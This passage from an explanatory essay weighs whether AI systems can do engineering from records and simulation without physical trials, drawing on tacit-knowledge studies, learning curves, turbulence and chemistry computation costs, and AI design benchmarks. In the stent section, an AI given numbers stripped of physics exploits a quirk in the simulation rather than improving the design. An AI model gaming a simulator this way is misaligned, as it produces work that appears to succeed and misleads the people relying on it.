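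| Habits of checking | Partly, in checklists and standards | Mostly, though no list covers every odd reading | Working on projects where mistakes come to light |
| Physical skill | Rarely | Only roughly | Practice, or a machine that does the job another way |
| Organization | Partly, in procedures and plant layouts | Partly | Joining a working plant, or starting one and fixing its faults |

### A laser that defeated its readers

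The best-known evidence that documents aren't enough comes from the TEA laser, a small laser that works in carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. When a Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, nobody else had got a gas laser to work at much more than half that pressure. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the technique reached seven British laboratories, using interviews with people there and at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

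Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned people with a working laser, or exchanged staff with them. Two attempts failed because the teacher had "all the particulars" but had never built one.

Part of the explanation is secrecy rather than tacit knowledge. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always shows you've done something but never includes enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

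But even experts willing to share what they knew left things out, because they didn't know what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a detail that made many copies of the laser fail. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long lead up to the top electrode. The long lead had too much inductance, meaning it resisted rapid changes in current, and the laser wouldn't work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

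A circuit diagram shows what connects to what, but not how long the wires are. Yet the missing knowledge can be written as a short instruction, "keep this lead very short", and it was tacit only until somebody noticed that the length mattered. A very able physicist might have worked it out, because the laser depends on pulses too short for an arc to form, and a capacitor discharges more slowly through a lead with more inductance (four times the inductance roughly doubles the time). But that physicist would have had other possible explanations to test too. A developer of the more advanced version of the laser had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

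People also learn from experience what they can ignore. One source laboratory supplied equations for the exact curve of a laser's electrodes, and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

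Collins concedes that the case probably suits the argument unusually well, because the field was new and experimental. Laboratories could also reinvent the laser without help, since a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians on the advanced version. Later articles were much more thorough, and one gave scale drawings, coordinates and part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from that article, but first phoned its authors to check the tolerances. The physicists in the study had an easy alternative to hard reading, so their failures don't show how far a more determined reader could have got.

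Collins also claimed, more boldly, that all knowledge, even algebra, rests partly on rules that may be impossible to state. A pupil has to know that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint pen, but not necessarily the same in two different equations, and no list of such rules would ever be complete. That may be true, but AI models have learned to use x by training on written examples, and they use it well enough that one of them, GPT-6 Astra, has solved research-level problems in physics.

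An AI can learn an unstated rule if the records contain enough examples of people following it. Mathematicians leave plenty of such examples because they work largely on paper, but laser builders work at a bench, and their circuit diagrams don't show details such as the length of a lead.

### Can know-how die out?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi use the idea of tacit knowledge to argue that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, anyone who started again would have to reinvent part of the technology rather than simply copy it.

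The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarizes evidence from two attempts to copy the American bomb. A spy gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several of its scientists had worked on the original project. In interviews, American designers insisted that they still needed human judgement, even with computer programs of up to a million lines of code. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that number was shrinking.

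The Soviet timetable is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country also had to produce the nuclear material in an economy wrecked by war. If producing the material took four years, the bomb would have taken at least that long, even with designers who understood the plans perfectly from the first day. Mackenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

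The American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore had already tested how far the open literature could take a newcomer. In 1964 it began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. It asked two young physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone, and a third joined later. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, the physicists could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing. The laboratory feared that an expert's raised eyebrow might give something away. The writing-only rule kept out much of the kind of tacit knowledge that the laser builders had picked up on their visits.

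The physicists finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory considered their design credible, and an experienced weapons designer told them it would have worked, but nobody built it and its only test was hypothetical.

This is some of the best evidence for claim (b), that existing records can be enough, but it has limits. Unlike the wartime scientists, the physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of newer literature. Ability probably mattered too. The National Security Archive reports that all three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and that the weapons designer who edited their report doubted that any three physicists could have done it.

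The experiment also left out engineering and manufacture, where the wartime project had needed far more skilled people than its physicists expected. Its result therefore doesn't really conflict with MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence, because people can learn enough from reading to produce a sound design but not enough to build it. A team might be able to draw up the imaginary Mars probe using only the library and still have to learn how to weld it.

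### Taking an old engine apart

Around 2012, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wanted to understand very large kerosene engines, which nobody there had worked on. The obvious model was the F-1. Its drawings still existed, but workers had built each engine by hand and left many small changes unrecorded, so the drawings did not fully describe any real engine.

NASA says the team disassembled and restored parts from two F-1s, a type of engine that had flown before most of the team's young engineers were born. They scanned one engine down to its bolts to make a computer model. They removed the other engine's gas generator, which drives the pumps, and fired it eleven times. Engineers who had worked on the original F-1 advised the team.

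On one injector plate, the team found that a worker had started drilling a hole in the wrong place, stopped, and drilled it in the right one. NASA would still have flown the engine. An engineer could learn from the plate, but not from the drawing, that the makers were willing to accept this mistake. Old hardware is therefore also a kind of recorded experience, although an AI can use it only if somebody scans it.

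The F-1 also had thousands of hand-made welds, some of which took a day. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, call this kind of skill somatic, meaning that it is in the body, and no drawing contains it. But engineers don't always need to recover a lost skill. A proposed new version of the F-1 would have cut the combustion chamber and nozzle from 5,600 manufactured parts to 40, using modern methods that need far fewer welds. Parts redesigned to avoid an old skill have no history, so somebody has to test them.

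### The learning curve

Economists usually measure experience by counting how many units a factory has made. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. This is Wright's law, and a graph of it is called a learning curve:

cost of unit n = cost of first unit × n^(−b)

If cost falls by 20% per doubling, b is about 0.32. The costs are then:

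| Unit | Cost compared with the first |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 80% |
| 4th | 64% |
| 8th | 51% |
| 16th | 41% |
| 1,024th | 11% |

The first doubling of cumulative production takes one extra unit, while the tenth takes 512. Mass-produced goods can go through many doublings. The cost of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 20% per doubling since the 1970s. A space agency that builds two probes of the same design gets one doubling.

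Practice is only one possible explanation for the curve. Cheaper products sell more, so falling costs can cause rising output as well as result from it. Costs may also fall over time because of changes outside the factory, such as better machine tools from another industry. When output grows steadily, all three explanations predict almost the same graph.

Production in the Second World War helps separate the effect of experience on costs from that of the passage of time. The United States decided how many weapons to make based on needs at the front rather than low prices. Output also rose sharply and then fell, so total production did not grow in step with time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used these conditions to study ships, aircraft, vehicles and hundreds of other military products. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to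 experience and half to the passage of time, though the effect of experience ranged from weak to strong across products.

### What does the learning?

Even the half that Lafond and colleagues attribute to experience may not come from practice. They measure experience by total output, so anything that grows with output, such as research spending, would look the same in their data.

American shipyards built Liberty cargo ships in large numbers during the Second World War, and the labour needed for each one fell quickly. Economists long treated this as a classic case of workers and managers learning on the job. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, went back to the wartime records and found that estimates of learning changed once they accounted for investment in new equipment, and that some of the apparent progress came from lowering the ships' quality.

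*What's Experience Got to Do With It?* (Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, 2000) uses detailed records on 221 chemicals from one large company. The chemicals whose costs followed the learning curve most closely were those on which the company had done specific research and development, mostly to improve how it made them. In general, production experience neither prompted nor guided this research. The company expected to sell more of the chemicals it had already made a lot of, so it had more to gain from making them cheaper.

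The evidence from solar panels is similar. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, estimated how much each cause contributed to the fall in cost from about $29 per watt in 1980 to about $1 in 2012. R&D contributed most over the whole period. Larger factories became almost as important after 2001, and learning by doing mattered less than either. MIT's *Surprisingly diverse innovations led to dramatically cheaper solar panels* (2025) reports that many of the key ideas came from outside the solar industry. That is encouraging for an AI that has read the literature of every industry, since few human engineers read far outside their own.

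These findings weaken the view that a factory has to make thousands of units before it can improve. They don't show that thinking can replace trials, because R&D itself consists largely of trials. A chemist who wants a cheaper process usually has to run it. But a few well-chosen experiments can apparently achieve more than a lot of repetition, so the evidence supports claim (c), that a good reasoner needs fewer trials, better than it supports (b).

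### Where a factory keeps its experience

A study of a car factory comes closest to showing where an organization's experience is held. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant that had just introduced a redesigned car and a new way of working. The average car had about 70 defects at first and fewer than 14 eight weeks later.

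Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift, whose workers had spent one week watching the first shift do their jobs. Almost from the beginning, the second shift had fewer defects than the first. It should have started with far more if the improvement had come from the workers' own practice. Absences also had little effect on defects. Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the learning was in the plant's equipment and organization rather than in individual workers.

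So people can pass on some hard-won experience in a week, if the newcomers join a plant whose faults others have already fixed. An AI that designs a new factory from documents doesn't have that advantage. It might gain some of that experience from the plant's software logs, which include even the torque a wrench applied to a bolt. The worst fifth of the assembly stations caused over 80% of the defects, so a reader of those logs would at least know where to look first.

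The experience transferred less well to new products. When the plant introduced another version of the car on the same basic platform, the new version had many more defects, and defects also rose in the versions already in production. Similarly, even experienced rocket builders often fail on the first flight of a new rocket.

### When does practice make people better?

Some people work at a job for decades without getting much better at it. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on why. On this account, an expert has built detailed mental models of a field through practice. A firefighter recognizes a typical garage fire at a glance and knows what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, the firefighter imagines the results of different plans, such as where a rescue harness would press on someone's body. Novices often have to reason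 everything out, and do badly because they don't know what is relevant.

Practice builds these models only if people find out how well they did. The psychologist James Shanteau listed test pilots, physicists, weather forecasters and livestock judges among the experts who perform well, and court judges, stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. Weather forecasters do much the same task every day and soon learn whether it rained, while intelligence analysts may face a new kind of question each time and never learn the answer.

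Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had disagreed about whether to trust expert intuition, agreed that it can be trusted only if the field contains stable patterns and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A 2014 meta-analysis similarly found that practice contributed more to performance in more predictable activities.

By these standards, an engineer who fires thrusters on a test stand should develop good intuitions about thrusters. A designer of space probes gets much less feedback on whole missions, because a career includes only a few. An AI without experience would therefore be at a bigger disadvantage working on a thruster than planning a whole mission.

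Sotala also describes a case in which general reasoning beat specialist knowledge. Volunteers in a forecasting tournament estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best of them, called superforecasters, had no special expertise on most of the questions but were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information. On a scale where zero is perfect and always guessing 50% scores 0.5, the superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year and other participants scored 0.37. The superforecasters reached 0.07 in their second year, so practice with feedback may have helped them too.

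The result may not carry over to engineering. Political forecasting gives professionals poor feedback, so they had gained little from their experience. A test pilot or an engine developer would probably be much harder to beat.

### People are too similar to settle it

Like the launch record, all of this evidence compares people with other people. Studies of such a narrow range of ability make ability look less important than it is.

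Suppose that ability accounts for 25% of the variation in how well all adults would do a certain job, and everything else, including experience, accounts for 75%. If an employer hires people whose abilities are half as spread out, the variation due to ability falls to a quarter, from 25 to 6.25, while the rest stays at 75. Ability then accounts for only 6.25 out of 81.25, or about 8%, of the variation among those employees, even though a given difference in ability affects performance as much as before.

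The laser study has this problem in an extreme form. The builders were nearly all professional physicists, so the most visible difference between those who succeeded and those who failed was whether they had had contact with a working laboratory. The study therefore cannot show what a much better physicist would have done with the same circuit diagram.

Beyond the human range, the benefits of ability might grow, or might stop once the reasoner has learned everything it can from the records. More ability should help most where the records contain clues that people overlook, such as the physics that pointed to the laser's lead, and least with facts that left no trace in the records, such as which drilling mistakes the F-1's makers could accept.

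Know-how can die with the last person who has it because people can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. An AI's skills are stored in a file, so if one AI learned by trial and error how to align a laser, its owner could copy that skill to thousands of others without anyone having to put it into words. Somebody would still have to run the first trials, and the copies might need some practice of their own if their equipment behaved differently.

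## How far can simulation replace building and testing?

An AI could run some of its first trials on a computer instead of on hardware. A simulation calculates how a machine will behave, often for a tiny fraction of what a physical test costs. To give the right answer, it needs three things:

- Correct equations. Engineers have excellent ones for flowing air, but much rougher ones for how a bearing wears or a glued joint ages.
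- Enough computing power to solve the equations. Otherwise engineers have to simplify them, and the simplification may leave out something important.
- True values for the particular object. The program for the lunar module's throttle used a sound law but the wrong engine delay.

A shortage of any of these creates a simulation gap, the difference between how a machine behaves in a model and in the world.

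### The cost of following every eddy

Physicists have had the equations for flowing air and water since the nineteenth century. The difficulty is that a turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes, and the smallest ones affect the largest. Engineers describe the range of sizes with the Reynolds number:

Reynolds number = speed × length / kinematic viscosity

Kinematic viscosity measures how much a fluid resists flowing, relative to its density. The higher the Reynolds number, the smaller the smallest eddies are compared with the whole flow. A wing 6 metres from front to back, flying at 250 m/s in the thin air at cruising height, has a Reynolds number of about 40 million. A model one-twentieth the size, tested at the same speed in ordinary air, reaches only about 5 million, so a wind tunnel is also an imperfect simulation.

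In *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, Yang and Griffin (2020) estimated how much computation it takes to simulate the flow over a flat plate. Following every eddy requires a grid fine enough for the smallest one and time steps short enough to track it. If the Reynolds number rises tenfold, the simulation needs about 110 times as many grid points and seven times as many time steps. The total work rises about 800-fold, nearly the cube of the increase in Reynolds number.

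Engineers reduce the computation by replacing some or all of the eddies with a formula for their average effect. RANS, the common method that needs the least computation, calculates only the average flow. *A formal log(Re)-cost framework for the engineering turbulence problem* (Li, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation RANS needs grows only with the logarithm of the Reynolds number.

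| What the computer calculates | Extra work when the Reynolds number rises from 1 million to 10 million |
|---|---|
| Every eddy | About 800 times |
| All but the smallest eddies | About 500 times |
| Large eddies, with a formula for the layer near the surface | About 14 times |
| Only the average flow (RANS) | About 17% |

A computer a million times as powerful could therefore simulate every eddy only up to a Reynolds number about 115 times as high.

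Better reasoning can also reduce the computation a simulation needs. A 2012 estimate assumed that the grid had to be as fine far from the surface as next to it. Without needing a new experiment, Yang and Griffin pointed out that the smallest eddies get bigger further from the surface, so the grid can be coarser there. If the Reynolds number rises a thousandfold, the grid then grows by a factor about 60 times smaller than the 2012 estimate suggested.

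Turbulence is also chaotic, like the pinball table, so nobody can predict each eddy for long. A wing designer usually needs only the average lift and drag, which is why RANS is useful. But no universal rule gives the effect of the eddies from the average flow. RANS formulas therefore contain numbers fitted to known flows, and they become unreliable where air separates from a surface, as it does over a wing that is about to stall.

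Li and colleagues tested whether machine learning could correct this. They trained two corrections on air flowing over a row of hills at a Reynolds number of 5,600, where a detailed calculation is feasible, then tested both at Reynolds numbers up to 37,000. The two did about equally well on the training flow. At higher Reynolds numbers, the first became steadily less accurate and predicted an unrealistically short region of separated air. The second, which had to obey a well-established law for the speed of air near a surface, stayed almost as accurate.

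A detailed calculation can sometimes replace the experiments that engineers would otherwise use for calibration. Theory also gave the researchers a reason to prefer the second correction in advance. But the two corrections looked much the same on the training flow, and measurements at higher Reynolds numbers were needed to confirm which one to trust.

### The cost of exact chemistry

Exact calculation is even harder in chemistry. The Schrödinger equation governs how electrons behave, and its solution, the wavefunction, gives a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Suppose a program represents space as a grid with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in total. Describing one electron then takes 1,000 numbers, and describing two takes a million. The ten electrons in a water molecule take 10^30, and the 28 in a sodium atom and a chlorine atom together take 10^84,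 more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Electrons are interchangeable, so a program can skip many duplicate arrangements, but far too many remain to store. More memory hardly helps, since in this example a million times as much makes room for only two more electrons.

Chemists usually avoid computing the full wavefunction. Their most popular approximation, density functional theory, works mainly with the density of electrons at each point in space. The computation grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so ten times as many electrons require about a thousand times as much. But chemists have to approximate part of the effect electrons have on one another. Simple versions can underestimate a material's band gap, which sets the colour of an LED, by half. More accurate methods need much more computation and still make errors.

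People learn which approximation suits which material largely by comparing calculated results with laboratory measurements. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to design nanoscale machines in one go, because nobody has measured most of the reactions that would build them.

Such a design may still be possible, because the exponential scaling applies to storing everything about any molecule, and a designer needs to know only a few things about particular ones. AlphaFold works without calculating what every electron does, and a very capable reasoner might find similar shortcuts elsewhere. But AlphaFold learned from a large archive of measured proteins. The disagreement is therefore about whether existing measurements are enough to find a shortcut for a new kind of chemistry and to show where it stops working, and nobody has settled this.

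### Values that nobody has measured

Unlimited computing power would not reveal the dimensions of a part that the factory made slightly wrong. Engineers from Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have set an exercise on such problems, which is to calculate whether a radome, the cover over an antenna, would stay attached to the roof of an airliner. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer et al., 2025) lists 21 sources of uncertainty for the radome. The first is the difference between the shape on the drawing and the shape the factory builds. Others include the stiffness of the joints and the air pressure inside the cover.

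That pressure is very hard to determine, so engineers usually calculate the loads at the lowest and highest values it could have. If the cover has enough margin to withstand both, they don't need to measure the actual pressure.

The list leaves out bird strikes and dangers nobody has thought of. Engineers usually cover these with safety factors, and Bekemeyer and colleagues say a real project might need a physical test because simulating these dangers could be impossible or too expensive.

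### How many wings Boeing tested

Some of the best figures on how many tests calculation has replaced come from Boeing's wind tunnels. *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (Council on Competitiveness, 2009) quotes Doug Ball, a chief engineer at Boeing, as saying that the company built and tested about 77 wings for the 767 in the 1980s. It needed only seven for the 787 and the 747-8.

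Other counts differ. Boeing (2003) said it had tested more than 50 wings for the 767 and expected to test no more than a dozen for the 787. Ball's slides, *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (2008), show the number falling from 77 to 11 over successive aircraft. Perhaps people counted small variations of a wing differently. Even so, all the figures imply a fall of at least three quarters.

The total amount of wind-tunnel testing fell much less, by about half according to Ball. Boeing (2004) planned more than 15,000 hours of it for the 787, enough to keep one tunnel running day and night for over 20 months. Software apparently let engineers reject most of the weak designs before building models, and they then tested the rest more thoroughly.

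Boeing also used the software to examine more combinations of loads. Engineers could handle six or seven for the 707, an airliner from the 1950s, but thousands by the time of the 787. Some of the improvement in computing therefore went into checking more of the design rather than doing fewer tests.

Computing probably isn't the only reason for the smaller number of wings either. By the time of the 787, Boeing had another 25 years of data on wings, and Ball's slides list lessons from existing aircraft alongside the software. Ball also asks where engineers will get their "gut feel" if they simulate more and test less.

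Boeing still tested the finished structure. Air & Space's *Then & Now* describes how engineers pushed up on a 787 wing and compared the actual bend with the predicted one. In 2009, tests on a full-size airframe showed that the area where the wings join the fuselage needed reinforcement, and Boeing postponed the first flight.

### When regulators accept a calculation

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker must show regulators that it is safe. Certification by analysis means doing part of this with calculations instead of tests. Bekemeyer and colleagues say that certification still rests fundamentally on physical testing, although regulators have accepted analysis for large antennas since the early 2000s.

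An antenna is a small change to an aircraft that has already passed its tests. Willem Doeland of the European regulator EASA told the journalist Button (2022) that the need for tests grows as a design moves away from what the agency is comfortable with. Boeing's chief aerodynamicist, Rob Gregg, expected that analysis could eventually replace half the conditions pilots now have to fly. He also hoped to use it for combinations of failures too dangerous to test in flight.

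Airliners are easiest to simulate in cruise, when the air flows smoothly over the wings. Juan Alonso, a professor at Stanford, told Button that RANS takes two to four hours on 500 processor cores to calculate the flow around a whole airliner in cruise. A large-eddy simulation, which calculates the bigger eddies directly, takes ten times as long and gives the same answer.

Near a stall, however, the two methods can differ by 10% to 15% in the maximum lift they predict for the wings, and the large-eddy simulation is more accurate. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an error of this size changes the estimated minimum flying speed by about 5% to 8%. In 2022, a more reliable calculation of such a manoeuvre needed 10,000 to 100,000 cores. Aerospace America (2025) reports encouraging progress since then, with several teams using large-eddy simulations to predict the maximum lift of a NASA test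 model.

Even a rough calculation can prevent a disaster. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet stalled just after takeoff on a test flight, killing all four people aboard. The crew was practising a takeoff with one engine pulled back to idle, and Gulfstream wanted to show that the jet could climb away at a low speed. According to US accident investigators, the company hadn't checked its target speeds with a simulation or similar analysis, which could have shown that they were unachievable. More careful reasoning might therefore have prevented the crash without any new data.

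Regulators sometimes accept analysis for reasons other than its accuracy. The nuclear industry commonly uses it because testing is so dangerous and expensive. A new method may also need extra testing before people trust it. Engineers at DLR compared a virtual approach with existing test results for the wing flaps of the Airbus A320, and the approach worked, but one of them told the journalist Dubois that people have to test more at the beginning.

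### Why do so many new chips fail?

Designers write the rules of a computer chip's logic themselves, and a file contains the complete design, so chips seem ideal for simulation. Yet Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of people working on custom chips said their project had achieved first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version is good enough for production.

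Siemens sells software for checking chips, so it benefits if companies worry about this. The survey is also fairly small. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a summary of the findings, reports that 320 participants worked on custom chips. If all of them answered, 5% is 16 people, and the true figure could be between about 3% and 8% because of sampling error alone.

The longer trend is harder to interpret. The success rate was between 30% and 33% in most of the surveys from 2010 to 2020, according to Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. But the method of recruiting participants changed in 2024, so Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against direct comparisons with earlier years. Part of the apparent drop may come from surveying different people.

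Failure was common even before 2024, and one reason is that a simulator tests only the situations somebody gives it. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs. Trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years. Engineers can often avoid this with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit is correct for every input. Reasoning then replaces an impossible number of tests, but only for the properties that somebody thought to state.

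Many faults appear only when the parts of a chip work together. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that the product can fail even when every block has passed its checks and the software has started up on a machine that imitates the chip. Teams may check the software, power supply and security separately, and nobody may have written down what each team assumes about the others. Simulation is also slow. If it runs a million times slower than the real chip, simulating one second of the chip's operation takes more than eleven days.

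Another reason is that companies use better tools to attempt harder designs. Between 2010 and 2020, chips became more complex and the methods for checking them improved, but the success rate barely changed. If designers had used the new methods on the chips of 2010, they would probably have succeeded more often. Inexperience may also lower the success rate. In 2024, the rate was especially low among companies that used to buy chips and had started to design their own, such as carmakers, according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

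Companies may also choose to stop checking before they have found every fault. A failed first version rarely destroys the project, so another month of simulation may not be worth the delay. The survey's author, Harry Foster, cautions that the data don't establish any single cause.

The low success rate is therefore weak evidence about whether chips need physical trials. A logic error is visible in the design file before anyone makes the chip, so a much better reasoner could find it without new data. Faults in timing or power may take new data to find, because they can depend on how the factory's transistors turn out.

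### Robots that learn in simulation

A robot can practise far faster in simulation than in the real world, without breaking anything when it falls. But small errors in the simulation can ruin what it learns. If the simulated floor is slightly too sticky, the robot may learn a way of walking that makes it slip on a real one.

Domain randomization is a common remedy. Engineers train the robot in thousands of simulations, each with a different friction, weight and motor delay, instead of looking for the exact friction of the floor. A controller that works in nearly all the simulations has a good chance of working in the real world. Some controllers also learn to adjust by moving the robot a little and measuring how it responds.

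In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. The hand then worked on a real cube, although it solved the hardest scrambles in only about a fifth of its attempts. A racing drone called Swift did better in 2023, when it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its makers at the University of Zurich also trained it in simulation, but they first flew the real drone, measured how its behaviour differed from the simulator's, and added those differences to the simulator. This took far fewer real flights than teaching the drone to race in the air would have.

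Like a safety factor, randomization lets engineers succeed without knowing the exact values. It usually reduces performance, because a walk that is safe on every floor won't be the fastest on any of them. It also fails if the true value is outside the range. For Apollo's throttle delay, a range of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds would have covered both the official figure and the one the programmers used, but not the real delay of about 0.075 seconds. A wider range would have solved that problem, but widening the range can't account for an effect that the simulator leaves out.

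### When a test becomes unnecessary

A calculation can replace a test if its error is smaller than the machine's margin and engineers have good reason to believe that it is. More computing power often reduces the error, but engineers usually have to compare the calculation with real machines to show that the error is small. Simulation therefore moves some of the testing from each new design to the model that many designs share.

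Simulation saves a lot of testing when there are many similar designs. If engineers need 200 tests to establish that a model is reliable, and each design would otherwise need 20, the model saves tests from the eleventh design onwards. Airliner antennas fit this pattern well. A probe with a new kind of engine may be the only design that uses its model, so its builders would do better to test the engine itself, unless earlier engines are similar enough for their test data to apply.

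Even then, simulation can make the tests more useful. Before anyone builds the probe's thruster, a reasoner could simulate 10,000 versions of it with different values for everything uncertain, such as friction in a valve or the size of the fuel droplets. If nearly all the versions that fail have a sticky valve, the engineers should test the valve first. If droplet size never affects the outcome, they probably don't need to measure it, provided the simulator models droplets correctly.

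## What have AI systems managed in engineering so far?

By late 2026, AI systems had designed machine parts, a small rocket engine and several hobby rockets. They had also planned drives for a rover on Mars and steered a robot inside the International Space Station. Most of the designs existed only in simulation. In the projects that reached hardware, people built the machines, and the AI drew on a lot of recorded or simulated experience.

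### Thousands of simulated rockets

In spring 2025, general-purpose language models had a lot of knowledge about rockets but were slow to learn from their own attempts. Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, connected several of them to a flight simulator. Each model chose the motor, body, fins, parachutes and launch angle, received the results, and tried again. One task was to reach an altitude of 3,048 metres, with extra points for low cost and a gentle landing. The other was to land as close as possible to a target 5.65 km away. For comparison, one person with several years' experience of university rocket competitions had ten attempts at the same tasks.

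These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Designer | Altitude, first attempt | Altitude, best | Landing, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced person | 44 | 77 | 92 |
| Claude 3.7 | 63 | 76 | 69 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 64 | 69 | 72 |
| Small model with reinforcement learning | 19 (average at the start) | 80 | 96 |

On the altitude task, Claude and o1 started with much better designs than the person, presumably because they had learned the principles from written records. But the person took the lead by the fifth attempt, and Claude was still slightly behind after thirty.

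Reinforcement learning is a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Simonds used it on a small model, with seven billion parameters. After about 3,000 simulated designs, the model was better than the person at both tasks. Comparing the best of thousands of designs with the best of ten favors the model, but by the end of training even its average design roughly matched the person's best.

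Practice therefore helped more than general ability in this case, which supports the view that experience is the limit. But all the practice was simulated. Making 3,000 real flights at one a week would take 58 years. The method also depends on a good simulator. This one had predicted the altitudes of several real rockets to within 2%, and few simulators of combustion or wear are that reliable.

### Fifteen simulations of a stent

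Newer models get much more out of each simulation. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that doctors expand inside a narrowed artery. Expansion strains the metal most at the bends of the tube's zigzag struts. The AI had to reduce that strain without using more metal, narrowing the opening or making the stent shorten more as it expands. It could change about 1,650 values in the computer model of the stent. Each simulation took about two hours, and the AI could run at most 15, including one of the original design.

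GPT-6 Astra reduced the strain by 32%, and using it cost $19. Tosca, an industrial program for refining shapes, reduced it by 10% with the same number of simulations and then stopped improving. Tosca moves the surface of a part in small steps, whereas the AI also changed the stent's proportions, for example by making parts of the struts a fifth longer. The researchers acknowledge that an expert might get better results from Tosca with different settings.

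Two further tests help separate the AI's prior knowledge from what it learned from the data. In the first, the researchers gave it the same numbers but removed the physics from the description. It then proposed a change that exploited a quirk in how the simulation held the stent in place, and the strain did not fall. In the second, they secretly swapped the strain results among the bends. Of the 18 bends the AI then predicted would be most strained, 14 were near the top of the false results and only one was near the top of the true results. The tests were small, with one answer in the first and two runs per condition in the second, but they suggest that the AI needed both its prior knowledge and the new data.

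Its predictions of the strain also became more accurate. In the first round, they were off by two to five times the random variation from rebuilding and re-simulating the same design. From the fourth round on, they were off by less than that variation.

This is an example of claim (c), success with far fewer trials, in simulation. Statistical methods usually need hundreds or thousands of simulations for problems with this many adjustable values. The AI's advantage was less consistent on a simpler problem with only four values, where a good statistical method could search all the possibilities. So the AI may help mainly by choosing sensibly what to change.

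Starostina and colleagues tested an earlier GPT-6 Astra design, which had cut the strain by 25%, in a slower, more detailed simulation that included damage to the metal and the squeezing of the stent before use. There the strain was 14% lower than in the original. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, but much of the gain seems to have disappeared in the better simulation, and more could disappear in tests on real metal.

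### Mistakes that anyone could find at a desk

Success on one stent doesn't show that AI can do engineering in general. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 101 design tasks in nine fields, from robotics to computer chips, using software to check whether each design worked. OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34% of the time. No model passed any task on analogue chips. But these models all date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what AI can do in late 2026.

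*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on a different skill, the use of 26 professional programs for engineering and 3D design. On a sample of 306 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored highest with 44.7 out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. The two tests are too different to show a trend, and neither includes the strongest models of autumn 2026.

The models did worst when a job required several programs in a fixed order, succeeding in only 6 of 168 attempts. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when it was moved between programs. In another, the AI entered a load as a pressure instead of a force. On four of these jobs, the models failed all 28 attempts by the prescribed route, but succeeded in 13 of 28 when the researchers let them choose their own software and order of work and checked only the final design.

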